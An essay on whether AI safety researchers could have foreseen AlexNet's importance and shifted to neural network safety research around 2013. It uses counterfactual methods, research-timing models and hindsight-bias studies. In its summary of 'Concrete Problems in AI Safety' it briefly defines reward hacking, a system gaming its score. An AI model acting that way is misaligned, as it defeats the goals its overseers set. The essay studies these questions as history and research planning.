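A good test of whether AlexNet's lesson was available is to compare people who had the same information and worries about AI. If they all expected little from neural networks, the evidence was probably too weak to persuade a reasonable person. If nearly all of them expected a lot and MIRI did not, MIRI's judgement looks poor. If they were divided, the evidence was compatible with both views, and the historian needs to find out why they disagreed.

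Legg and Yudkowsky are the closest match. Both thought AI might be the greatest danger of the century, and Legg had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from Yudkowsky's institute. They disagreed about method before AlexNet existed. Legg said in the 2011 interview that some theoretical issues were worth studying, but without a concrete understanding of AGI, "an abstract analysis of the issues is going to be very shaky". So a sympathetic and well-informed researcher had publicly warned MIRI about its approach a year before the contest.

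The match isn't perfect, because Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and had asked several neuroscientists how soon they would understand the way the brain learns from rewards. Yudkowsky could have asked them too, so the same information was available to both men even though they had looked into different things.

Dario Amodei and Yudkowsky, who discussed learned vision systems at the October 2013 meeting, are a second pair. In a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which the two published, Yudkowsky gave Amodei's view of language models some credit because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction". Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky himself had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky replied, "not especially that come to mind", and said that his view of the future did not lead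 him to expect to know such things.

More information did not always lead to more confidence in deep learning. One LessWrong contributor, who left a doctoral programme in AI in 2016, later recalled thinking that deep learning was a fad. Another recalled becoming convinced sometime between 2010 and 2014, on realising that the usual way of training large networks seldom gets stuck on a bad solution. Jitendra Malik had doubted this after the Florence workshop. These are memories, but they suggest that the two sides often disagreed over a particular technical belief that people could have checked.

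So the people who could best have judged AlexNet were divided, and the two best-known of them had taken their positions before it appeared. Not every competent person could see where neural networks were heading, but it was possible to take the possibility seriously, as Legg did in public. The fair criticism of MIRI is that AlexNet gave it a reason to reconsider its existing bet, and that its 2014 research shows little sign that it did. Yudkowsky did revise his views after AlphaGo in 2016, which he said had shown that existing techniques would probably go further towards generality than he had expected. The successes of 2012 in vision, speech and drug discovery already pointed that way, though less strongly.

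"Nobody could have known" is an empty excuse if its defenders can dismiss any evidence against it by calling everyone who was right lucky and every sign ambiguous. One LessWrong contributor suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen modern neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid speeding up their development. The same could be said of anyone who stayed silent or sounded sceptical, so no public document could count against the suggestion.

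Defenders who want the excuse taken seriously should say what evidence would refute it. One example would be a 2013 memo in which someone at MIRI argued that neural networks might reach AGI first and proposed studying their safety, together with evidence that colleagues rejected the idea without looking into it. Critics should likewise say what research plan for 2013 they would have accepted as a reasonable response to AlexNet, including one that kept most of MIRI's staff on mathematics.

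## Whether earlier attention was feasible

A critic who faults the AI safety field for having no research plan on neural networks in 2013 assumes that someone could have carried one out. That would have required four conditions, and the criticism fails if any one of them was not met.

1. Information that AlexNet might matter was available.
2. Somebody who worried about AI risk had the skills, time and money to act on it.
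3. Useful work existed for that person to do.
4. The work was worth more than whatever the person would have given up to do it.

By the end of 2013, vision researchers had reproduced AlexNet's result and newspapers had been covering deep learning for a year, so the information was available. This was much less clear in October 2012. The other three conditions are harder to check because they concern things that few or no people did.

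### Rules for judging what might have happened

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for judging counterfactuals about world politics, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses one by one in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. Under these rules, the historian should state exactly what changes and what follows from it, and the steps in between should be compatible with each other and with the change. The counterfactual should alter as few established facts as possible and be consistent with known causal laws and statistical regularities. The principles it relies on should also make predictions that hold up elsewhere.

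The political scientist Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, keeps versions of the first four rules but drops the last two. He objects that history and political science have hardly any established laws, so such strict rules would exclude most of the questions worth asking. The same objection applies here, because no law predicts how a small research field responds to a result in a neighbouring one. A historian has to rely on rougher knowledge, such as how long people take to learn a new subject.

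Lebow's version of the rule about stating exactly what changes also covers the conditions that the change would require. His example is the Black Death. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures would have saved many lives in the fourteenth century. This seemingly small change would have required towns to believe that people could stop a disease from spreading, and to have the power to halt trade against the wishes of rich merchants.

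The claim that MIRI should have spent 2013 making chatbots safe fails in the same way, because it requires MIRI's staff to have known about a technology that did not exist. A more modest claim is that a few people who already worried about AI could have taken Geoffrey Hinton's online course and gone on to study neural networks. This would have required very little about the past to be different, since David Krueger did it without any other change to the events of 2012.

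If AlexNet's importance had been obvious enough in 2012 to convince the whole safety field, companies and universities would have moved faster too, and safety researchers would have gained little or no head start. A critic who imagines everybody else still reacting as slowly as they really did also breaks the rule about compatible steps. The economic historian Robert Fogel made the same mistake when he argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because people would have had a reason to invent the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars that early would have built railways as well.

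The effects of an imagined change also depend on how it comes about. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. Likewise, if a new donor had paid for neural network research in 2013, the field would have lost nothing, but if MIRI had moved its own staff to that research, some of their mathematics would have been lost.

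Virmajoki thinks historians can usually avoid this problem by imagining a change with no side effects. Lebow considers such changes "no more realistic than surgical air strikes". Virmajoki's approach works well for identifying causes, but Lebow's is better for deciding whether to blame someone, since people can only be at fault for passing up an option they had.

One test of whether an option was real, proposed by the historian Niall Ferguson, is whether anyone considered it at the time. Lebow points out that Ferguson's own claim that a bigger German army might have prevented the First World War fails this test, because the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan. Research on neural networks meets the test better, because Shane Legg publicly warned in 2011 that abstract analysis would be shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI, and Dario Amodei asked MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky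 about a learned vision system in October 2013.

The wording of a counterfactual question can affect the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome became impossible. Logically, the two questions have the same answer, but the experts gave a later date when asked about the violent outcomes. A historian of AI safety could ask both when it became inevitable that the field would turn to neural networks late and when an earlier turn became impossible. If the dates differ, the wording has affected the historian's judgment.

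### Why neural networks looked bad for so long

Gwern's draft essay on why deep learning was a surprise contains the best-developed argument that people could not have known sooner. Gwern attributes the surprise to an "epistemic trap" that works in four steps.

1. A method that learns almost everything from data needs a lot of data and computing power. While these are scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program.
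2. The general method therefore loses most comparisons, and few people work on it or pay for it.
3. Finding the techniques that make it work takes many failed experiments. Nobody will pay for those on a supercomputer without a successful prototype, and nobody can build the prototype without the experiments.
4. Computing eventually becomes so cheap that a researcher with one graphics chip and hardly any funding can run the experiments. Good results then appear suddenly.

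An invented example shows how long the first step can last. A hand-designed program starts with an error rate of 60%, and a learning program starts at 100%. Each doubling of computing power cuts the hand-designed program's error rate by 3.4% of its current value and the learning program's by 6.7%. The learning program improves faster from the beginning, but it needs almost 15 doublings to catch up, when both have an error rate of about 36%. At one doubling every two years, that takes nearly 30 years.

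A graph of the two error rates would have shown well in advance that the lines would cross. Gwern, who is usually willing to trust such graphs, can't remember seeing one for neural networks and asks "what graph should I have believed". Drawing it would have required experiments at many levels of computing power, including some that researchers could not yet afford.

Gwern concludes that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks win in the 1970s and deep learning arrives decades early. In Gwern's view, inventing convolution or backpropagation sooner would have made little difference, because researchers had plenty of ideas but no way to tell which were good.

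*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a similar history but attributes the delay to hardware. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1960s and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, yet deep networks took about three decades to gain wide acceptance. The ordinary processors of the time moved data through a single channel and were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, the main operation in a neural network. Most of the special machines built in the 1980s and 1990s suited logic programs better, and the chips made for neural networks had no mass market to pay for them. Video games created a market for graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks.

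Hooker calls this a fluke, whereas Gwern thinks the delay was inherent in the method. On Hooker's account, a much earlier start would have been possible if the right chips had found a mass market in 1990. Gwern would expect the search for good techniques to take a long time anyway. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Experiments on language models support part of Gwern's first step. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. By extrapolation, they estimated that it needed about 77 times less at the scale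 of computing researchers used in 2017. Small experiments can therefore greatly understate a method's advantage. But the transformer was already ahead in the smallest comparison, and both designs are neural networks, so the result doesn't show that a better method can perform worse than its rivals for decades.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019 as methods improved. A 44-fold saving equals about five and a half doublings, or 11 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years. Somebody using the methods of 2019 might therefore have matched AlexNet on the computers of about 2001, if enough labelled photographs had existed. This figure is very rough, but it fits Gwern's view that earlier success was physically possible and that people lacked knowledge they could gain only by experiment.

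Krizhevsky's network required the ImageNet photograph collection and Nvidia's CUDA software, neither of which existed in 2001. According to Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li's team calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to select and label the images for ImageNet. The team finished in two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and released the collection in 2009. CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006, let programmers use the company's graphics chips for other calculations. Krizhevsky's chips made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. His network took five or six days to train, so even if training had been only a hundred times slower, each attempt would have taken about a year and a half.

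ImageNet and CUDA were both available by 2009, so a result like AlexNet might have come two or three years earlier than it did, but hardly any earlier than that.

There is reason to be careful with Gwern's conclusion, because by the time of the draft, deep learning had succeeded and Gwern thought it increasingly likely that large networks of simple units could reach AGI. Someone who knows the outcome can easily find reasons why it had to happen when it did, and "no alternate history" is a strong claim about events that happened only once. The dependence on ImageNet and graphics chips is better evidence, because the dates are on record and don't depend on anyone's current view of scaling.

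### From decades to three years

Gwern asks whether deep learning could have arrived decades sooner. The dispute about AlexNet is over whether people worried about AI risk could have turned to deep learning in, for example, 2013 instead of 2016. A defender who uses Gwern's argument in that dispute is answering a different question.

After 2012, the argument even supports the critics. On Gwern's account, the trap ends when a single graphics chip is enough to set records and produce "undeniable hard results". AlexNet, which ran on two, was such a result. The equipment for experiments was also quickly becoming cheap enough for a small charity to buy. Hooker points out that Google's 2012 image network used 16,000 processor cores, and that a paper a year later solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

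AlexNet showed that neural networks could recognise objects, but the evidence that they might lead to AGI required far larger networks, which nobody could afford to train in 2013. Anyone who insisted on that evidence had to wait. Whether it was reasonable to insist depends on what they were deciding to do, since spending a year learning about neural networks requires much less certainty than permanently changing direction.

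### Who could have acted

Few people both worried about AI risk and had the relevant skills. Gwern's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* describes it as an old view held by a few neural network pioneers. Most of them were not publicly worried about AI risk, and most people who were worried did not believe the hypothesis. Legg believed it and was worried, but he was busy running DeepMind.

A few others were able to act and did so. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt took part in MIRI's October 2013 meeting. In June 2016 they and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out research problems for the machine learning of the time. Amodei, a former biophysicist, had moved to Google's AI laboratory by then.

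This shows that someone outside machine learning could enter the field in those years and work on safety. Doing so could take years, as two years and eight months passed between the meeting and the paper. Neither of them worked on safety full-time throughout, so a determined group might have been faster.

MIRI's mathematicians would have had to learn a largely experimental subject, in which supervisors passed much of the know-how directly to students. A mathematician in their thirties with a research programme under way would have given up more by switching than Krueger, who had no programme to abandon. In 2013, perhaps a handful of people met the second condition, most of them students or people changing careers. A critic can reasonably ask why the institutes didn't try to hire them.

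### What safety researchers could have worked on in 2013

The clearest example of work that was feasible at the time is a discovery that other people made. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared in December 2013, reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image network give the wrong answer. To make such an altered image, called an adversarial example, a researcher searches for a tiny adjustment to the pixels that pushes the network towards a mistake. The same image often caused errors in other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on different photographs.

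A safety researcher with a trained network could have found this earlier in 2013, since the search used a standard optimisation method, but researchers had no reason to look. The discovery did not require AlexNet either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that much simpler classifiers have the same weakness.

Doing something about the problem was harder. Training a network on adversarial examples can make it more robust, but it would have needed vast numbers of examples, and in 2013 each one required a slow search. The 2014 paper replaced the search with a quick calculation of which way to nudge each pixel. Even then, no network could both resist adversarial examples and match the best networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures.

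Learning from human preferences was less feasible. In this approach, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two examples of a program's behavior, and the program learns from these choices what the person wants. Researchers had tried versions of it on small problems by 2011. Applying it to neural networks required networks that could learn to act, not just classify, and DeepMind did not publish its first network that learned to play Atari games from the screen until December 2013. Training such networks remained unreliable for some time, and the best-known demonstration of the combined method dates from 2017. In 2013 a researcher could have worked out the theory and tested it on toy problems.

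*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five problems. Reward hacking occurs when a system games its score. Side effects are damage that a system does while pursuing its goal, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase. Scalable supervision is needed when checking every action would be impractical, and safe exploration is needed when a system learns by trial and error but some errors are disastrous. Distributional shift occurs when a system encounters situations unlike those it learned from.

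| Problem | Possible in 2013 | Missing in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Finding them by a slow search | A quick way to make them for training |
| Human preferences | Theory and small experiments | Reliable methods for training networks to act |
| Side effects | Definitions, and tests in very simple simulated worlds | Capable learning agents in varied simulations |
| Reward hacking | Theory and constructed examples | Agents able to find loopholes that nobody had planted |
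| Scalable supervision | Learning from a few labelled images | Agents doing tasks too long or complex to check fully |
| Safe exploration | Methods for small or well-understood systems | Neural network agents and shared simulators for comparing them |
| Distributional shift | Testing image networks on unfamiliar kinds of photograph | Little beyond standard tests |

Much of this work had predecessors. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), the 2016 paper surveyed about 170 others. Some of those came out after 2013, so the count doesn't measure how much was available then, but nobody would have had to start all five subjects from scratch.

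The table's obvious weakness is that it takes its problems from a list written in 2016. A researcher in 2013 would have had to find the problems without that list, and would probably have chosen some that nobody now remembers. This weakness affects distributional shift and adversarial examples least, because anyone who asked how an image network might fail could have thought of testing it on strange pictures. The third condition therefore held for work on recognition failures. For work on systems that act, which are closer to what the safety field feared, it held only in theory until about 2014 or 2015.

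### When early work is worth most

Two researchers studied the timing of work on AI risk soon after AlexNet. One was the philosopher Toby Ord, whose July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* starts from what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about what will help, so early work may address the wrong danger or use the wrong approach. Later researchers may also have better tools, or mainstream scientists might have done the work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

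Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. Ord's examples are finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction, acquiring skills, and attracting more people. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, although Ord is least sure about this.

Ord's reasoning supports finding out early whether neural networks were likely to lead to AGI, because that would have checked the field's direction, but delaying most of the detailed research on making them safe. A defender could cite the case for delay to excuse the field for leaving neural networks alone, since the median expert in a survey at the time gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left plenty of time. But that case applies to all specific research, including MIRI's mathematics, which could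 also have turned out to suit the wrong kind of AI.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned considerations like these into formulas. The report compares work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came after 20 to 70 years.

Nobody knows how hard these problems are, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving one rises with the logarithm of the total work it receives. Ten times as much work then always adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the total is *r*, a little extra work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, so it helps most on a problem that few people will ever work on. Multiplying by the probability *p* of facing the problem, and by the relevance *n* of work done now, gives

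value of extra work ∝ *p* × *n* / *r*.

For the soon problem S and the later problem L, the ratio of the two values is

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute to estimate the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early AI seemed much less likely than later AI, but so few people would have time to prepare for it that extra work on it was worth about three times as much.

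A second model assumes that today's work attracts more work in future, so that a 1% increase now remains a 1% increase. What matters then is *h*, the work that people have done so far:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S).

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the models. The inputs are very uncertain. The first model's result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate of each ratio, to 153, using the highest.

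The same formulas can compare neural networks with every other route to AGI. For someone in 2013 who gave neural networks a 10% chance of being the route, the probability ratio was 1 to 9. If the safety field had put 30 researcher-years into work that didn't involve neural networks and one into work that did, the second model gives 1/9 × 30 = 3.3 in favour of neural networks. If counting relevant work by mainstream researchers raises the one year to five, the result falls to 0.67. These inputs are invented, and the logarithm breaks down close to zero, where it makes the first hour of work infinitely valuable. The example still shows that a person could have doubted neural networks and had good reason to work on them, because almost nobody else in the field was doing so.

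The first model is less favourable, since *r* includes future work. If neural networks turned out to be the route to AGI, many people would eventually start working on their safety, as hundreds have. A few early years of direct research would then be a small part of the total.

Cotton-Barratt did not apply the formulas to neural networks. He and his colleagues did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the time, according to the summary of his grant project reproduced in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016). They were partly right, as the transformer appeared in 2017, but it is still a neural network that learns by backpropagation. Someone who expected architectural details to change could reasonably have put off studying them while still learning how neural networks behave in general.

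In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for one person's plans. The same argument can apply to uncertainty about what kind of AI it will be. An individual mathematician at MIRI may have been right to stay with mathematics, even if the field was wrong to have almost nobody working on neural networks.

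### Five researchers in 2013

In a rough hypothetical, five people who already worry about AI risk begin studying neural networks in January 2013 instead of January 2016. They know only what was public at the time, and nothing else changes, including AlexNet and DeepMind. At an assumed cost of $70,000 each, they would need $350,000 a year, a fifth of AI Impacts' estimate of what the whole AI risk field spent in 2014.

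| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time each person needs to learn the subject | One year | One year |
| Value of a year's early work, compared with a year's work in 2016 | One-tenth, as Ord suggests | Half |
| Recruits | None | The group grows by half each year |
| Useful work by January 2016, in researcher-years of 2016 | 5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1 | (5 + 7.5) × 0.5 = 6.25 |
| People with at least a year's experience by then | 5 | About 11 |
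| Effect on other researchers | None | A list like *Concrete Problems* appears 18 months early |

In the low estimate, the group picks problems that need better tools, or finds adversarial examples a few months before someone else would have. The gain is one researcher-year, or about 12 days of work for a technical field of 30 people. Even the high estimate, 6.25 researcher-years, is only two and a half months of the field's work.

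The larger difference is in people and influence. Eleven researchers who understood neural networks would have been a large share of the technical field in early 2016, and they could have trained the researchers who joined after AlphaGo. A published list of problems might have attracted machine learning researchers who had no interest in decision theory.

The high estimate requires the five to learn quickly, find problems that suit the available tools, persuade mainstream researchers to take them seriously, and keep their recruits from leaving for better-paid work. Lebow warns that the probabilities in such a chain multiply. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before, all four happen about 6% of the time, and if each has an 80% chance, 41% of the time. The 18 months also look optimistic. If the group took as long as Amodei and Steinhardt did between the October 2013 meeting and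 their paper, its list would appear in September 2015, only nine months before theirs.

Later events could also have erased the lead. Lebow gives the example of the Spanish Armada. Two historians argue that if Spain had conquered England in 1588, it would probably have lost the country fairly soon under a weaker king. The safety field grew quickly after 2015 and turned to neural networks anyway, so a lead of a year or two might have made little difference by 2020. Its effect would have lasted longer if the early group had shaped what the newcomers worked on.

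Earlier attention could also have done harm. Five capable people studying neural networks might have improved them, or taken jobs at companies racing to build them, and so brought the danger closer. If the five had come from MIRI or Oxford, the field would have lost 15 researcher-years of other work. People still dispute how much that work was worth.

A much cheaper option would have been for one person to spend six months in 2013 reading the papers, interviewing researchers in Toronto and Montreal, and writing a report on whether neural networks might lead to AGI and what would count as a sign that they were. At the same rate of pay, this would have cost $35,000, or 2% of the field's spending in 2014. It would have needed no new tools, and it was the kind of early work that Ord considered most valuable.

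## Checking a verdict for hindsight and recording judgements in advance

A report on neural networks written in 2013 would show historians what a careful reader expected of the technology at the time. Without one, historians have to reconstruct that expectation while knowing that neural networks later succeeded. Psychologists have tested several ways to reduce the influence of such knowledge, and historians have proposed others.

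### Warnings and counter-explanations

Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect". *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a much earlier report for the US Department of Defense, offers a reason. People who learn an outcome immediately fit it into what they already know, often without noticing, so they can't tell what they would have to undo.

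Explaining how things could have gone otherwise works better. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested this on judgements of scientific results, so their study is especially relevant to AlexNet. They were interested in people who call a study unnecessary because its results were so predictable. According to the summary by Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, people who read about an experiment and its result found the result less surprising, and thought it more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated, than people who considered the same result only as a possibility. When those who knew the result had to explain how the opposite could have happened, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

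FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the study's first experiment, with 608 participants and an average *d* of 0.40, almost the same as Guilbault and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.39. The 0.40 figure measures the size of the bias, not how much of it a counter-explanation removes.

In a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) call the technique consistently effective and describe a test of it on physicians. The physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each candidate diagnosis, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease, might be true. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

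Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment about the war between the British and the Gurkhas, the subject of Fischhoff's original passage. People who had to produce two thoughts about an outcome that didn't happen came to see it as more likely, but those who had to produce ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the outcome was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hirt and Markman found that considering any other outcome had benefits similar to those of considering the exact opposite of what happened.

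A historian could write down two ways the 2012 AlexNet result might have had little effect. Networks trained on ImageNet might have failed at object detection, as some vision researchers in Florence suspected. Or error rates might have stopped falling in 2013 because larger networks needed more labelled photographs than anyone could afford. Both are easy to imagine because they were real possibilities in October 2012.

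*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* notes that the technique may work simply because people who consider an alternative split the difference between the two outcomes, or retreat to the middle because they feel less certain. Suppose a well-informed reader at the end of 2013 would have given an 80% chance that neural networks would take over computer vision. A historian who starts at 90% and retreats to 55% has moved further from the right answer, even though the lower figure looks less biased. In an experiment, researchers can find the right answer by asking a group that never hears the outcome, but for AlexNet it can only come from evidence from the period.

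Munnich and colleagues also got less clear results than the earlier work. They tested 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, expecting those who knew a study's result to find it less surprising and more likely to replicate, but found little sign of this. They suspect that asking participants to explain an alternative outcome before giving their ratings removed the bias. Every group did this, so the experiments can't test that explanation.

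Some evidence suggests that people can partly set aside an outcome they know. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had the same people judge the probability of an outcome three times. People who already knew the outcome gave lower probabilities when instructed to judge as if they didn't. Similar instructions worked much less well for Fischhoff's participants in 1975, so a historian shouldn't rely on being able to ignore a known outcome.

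Choosing experts as judges does little to prevent hindsight bias. One review found less bias among experts, but a later and larger review by Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between expertise and bias. Roese and Vohs think the effect of expertise depends on feedback. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, while political experts may wait years and then dispute the answer. People who judge the long-term importance of AI results are in the same position as the political experts.

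### Reading the record in order

*For Those Condemned to Study the Past* considers even counter-explanations inadequate on their own, and recommends going back to the original uncertainty. For the attack on Pearl Harbor, that would mean reading the messages that reached the American commanders before seven that morning. The paper's most extreme example is Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, who tried not to learn about anything that happened after the period of Lee's life he was working on. The paper calls this admirable but a little naive, since nearly everyone knows that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

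Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2014, tried something similar with AI after moving to Open Philanthropy. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up the original sources of famous predictions, and asked how he would have reacted to them at the time.

The original sources made some of the early hype look less extreme. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can. People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained enough errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make his denial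 credible.

Muehlhauser then read the critics. He didn't think a 1961 book by the librarian Mortimer Taube would have persuaded him. He had expected little from a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but found its criticisms of the AI methods of the 1960s "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He guessed that the report would have persuaded him at the time.

He gives several reasons to doubt that guess. In 1965, he might have misunderstood the report's arguments, or assumed they contained a subtle error because the experts rejected them. He might not have opened it at all, since a philosopher's attack on prestigious computer scientists would not have seemed promising. He admits that he "will never know" what it is like to read Dreyfus without knowing what happened in AI over the next 50 years.

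AlexNet is an especially relevant case because a safety researcher might never have opened the report. Someone working on decision theory in October 2012 first had to hear about a contest in another field and decide that it was worth an afternoon. Critics usually ask instead what a safety researcher should have concluded from the paper.

To repeat the exercise for AlexNet, someone other than the reader would choose documents from October 2012 to December 2013, using rules that don't depend on later fame, and sort them by date. The reader would go through them one month at a time and, before moving on to the next, write down which documents they would have read at the time, how likely it was that neural networks would dominate computer vision within five years, and how likely it was that neural networks would lead to AGI.

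This makes it harder to use evidence from late 2013 to judge people in 2012, though it won't make anyone forget the outcome. Muehlhauser could also check part of the exercise in his own case by writing down how he thinks he reacted to deep learning in 2012 and 2013, then comparing that with his emails.

The dates in such recollections need care. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched events and repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was. Afterwards they remembered the pattern of their estimates well, but placed the whole pattern too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the size of the error can't be applied to memories of a decade. Still, a witness who became convinced about neural networks in stages, between 2013 and 2016, may remember the stages correctly but sincerely date them from 2012. An interviewer can ask what job the witness had at each stage,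 or which conference they had just attended, and check those dates.

### Predicting what an archive will show

A historian who opens an archive with a theory in mind can usually find something that fits it. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians first state what they expect to find and how confident they are. They call this a retrodiction, a prediction about the past made before seeing the evidence that could test it.

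Gill and colleagues point out that historians already make retrodictions without labelling them. One historian concluded that Britain's unpaid First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, as Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt became close. This conclusion implied that later records would contain few arguments about the debts, but archives on both sides of the Atlantic have since shown that the tension lasted for decades.

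A historian can put retrodictions at the end of an article for others to test, or publish them in a report just before visiting an archive or starting interviews. Historians can also test the claims in older books as new evidence appears. The most ambitious proposal is a tournament in which organisers who have seen a set of documents ask many historians to predict their contents. A tournament would produce enough predictions to find out who predicts well and why.

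As an invented example for AlexNet, suppose MIRI agreed to open its staff emails from October 2012 to December 2013. A critic and a defender of the AI safety field would each write down probabilities before the emails were opened. The last column shows what the emails turn out to contain.

| Retrodiction about the emails | Critic | Defender | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone mentions the ImageNet result | 40% | 85% | Yes |
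| Someone compares neural networks with other routes to AGI | 30% | 70% | Yes |
| Someone proposes research on the safety of neural networks | 10% | 35% | No |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The critic's score is (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01)/3 = 0.29 and the defender's is (0.02 + 0.09 + 0.12)/3 = 0.08. The defender did much better, but three questions about one set of emails are too few to show that the defender generally understands the period better. The critic was right to doubt the third retrodiction, which matters most to the complaint about MIRI's research.

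Before anyone read the emails, both sides would have to agree on terms, such as whether a forwarded link counts as a mention and what to conclude if a former employee's account no longer exists. Gill and colleagues recommend this kind of cooperation between opponents. They also warn that the evidence for some retrodictions may never appear. Unlike many government archives, a charity's emails have no fixed release date, so interviews may be the more realistic test.

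Gill and colleagues don't assume that historians will be good at forecasting. In one study, social scientists were no more accurate than ordinary Americans at forecasting how depression, prejudice and other measures would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Judgements made in retrospect can establish whether people noticed AlexNet and what they did next, but not whether its importance was foreseeable, because both the critic and the defender know what neural networks later achieved.

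### Raters who don't know the outcome

To find out how important AlexNet looked at the time, researchers could show documents from 2012 and 2013 to people who don't know what followed. Fischhoff's students could judge the Gurkha war fairly because few of them had heard of it. But almost everyone who could understand the ImageNet results today knows that neural networks won, so the researchers would have to disguise the results.

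They could replace names with letters. Raters would read that "method A" had twice been popular and twice disappointed its supporters, that it had then won a contest by ten percentage points, and that experts disagreed about what the win meant. They would also read similar descriptions of results that had less influence, such as the Google object detector that won a prize in 2013. They would then estimate how likely each method was to dominate its field.

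Half the raters, chosen at random, would also learn what happened to each method. The difference between the two groups' estimates would measure hindsight bias about AlexNet, which no existing experiment has measured. The uninformed group's average estimate would roughly measure how AlexNet looked at the time.

The number of raters depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

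*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. If *d* is 0.40, as in the replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's study, that comes to 98 people in each group. Testing a remedy that halves the bias is more expensive, because the difference between raters who use the remedy and raters who don't is then only 0.20, which requires 392 in each group.

Disguising the story by replacing names with letters removes information that specialists had in 2012, such as which laboratories were careful and which researchers exaggerated. Some raters would still recognise the story. The researchers should ask raters at the end whether they recognised it, and report the results with and without those who did.

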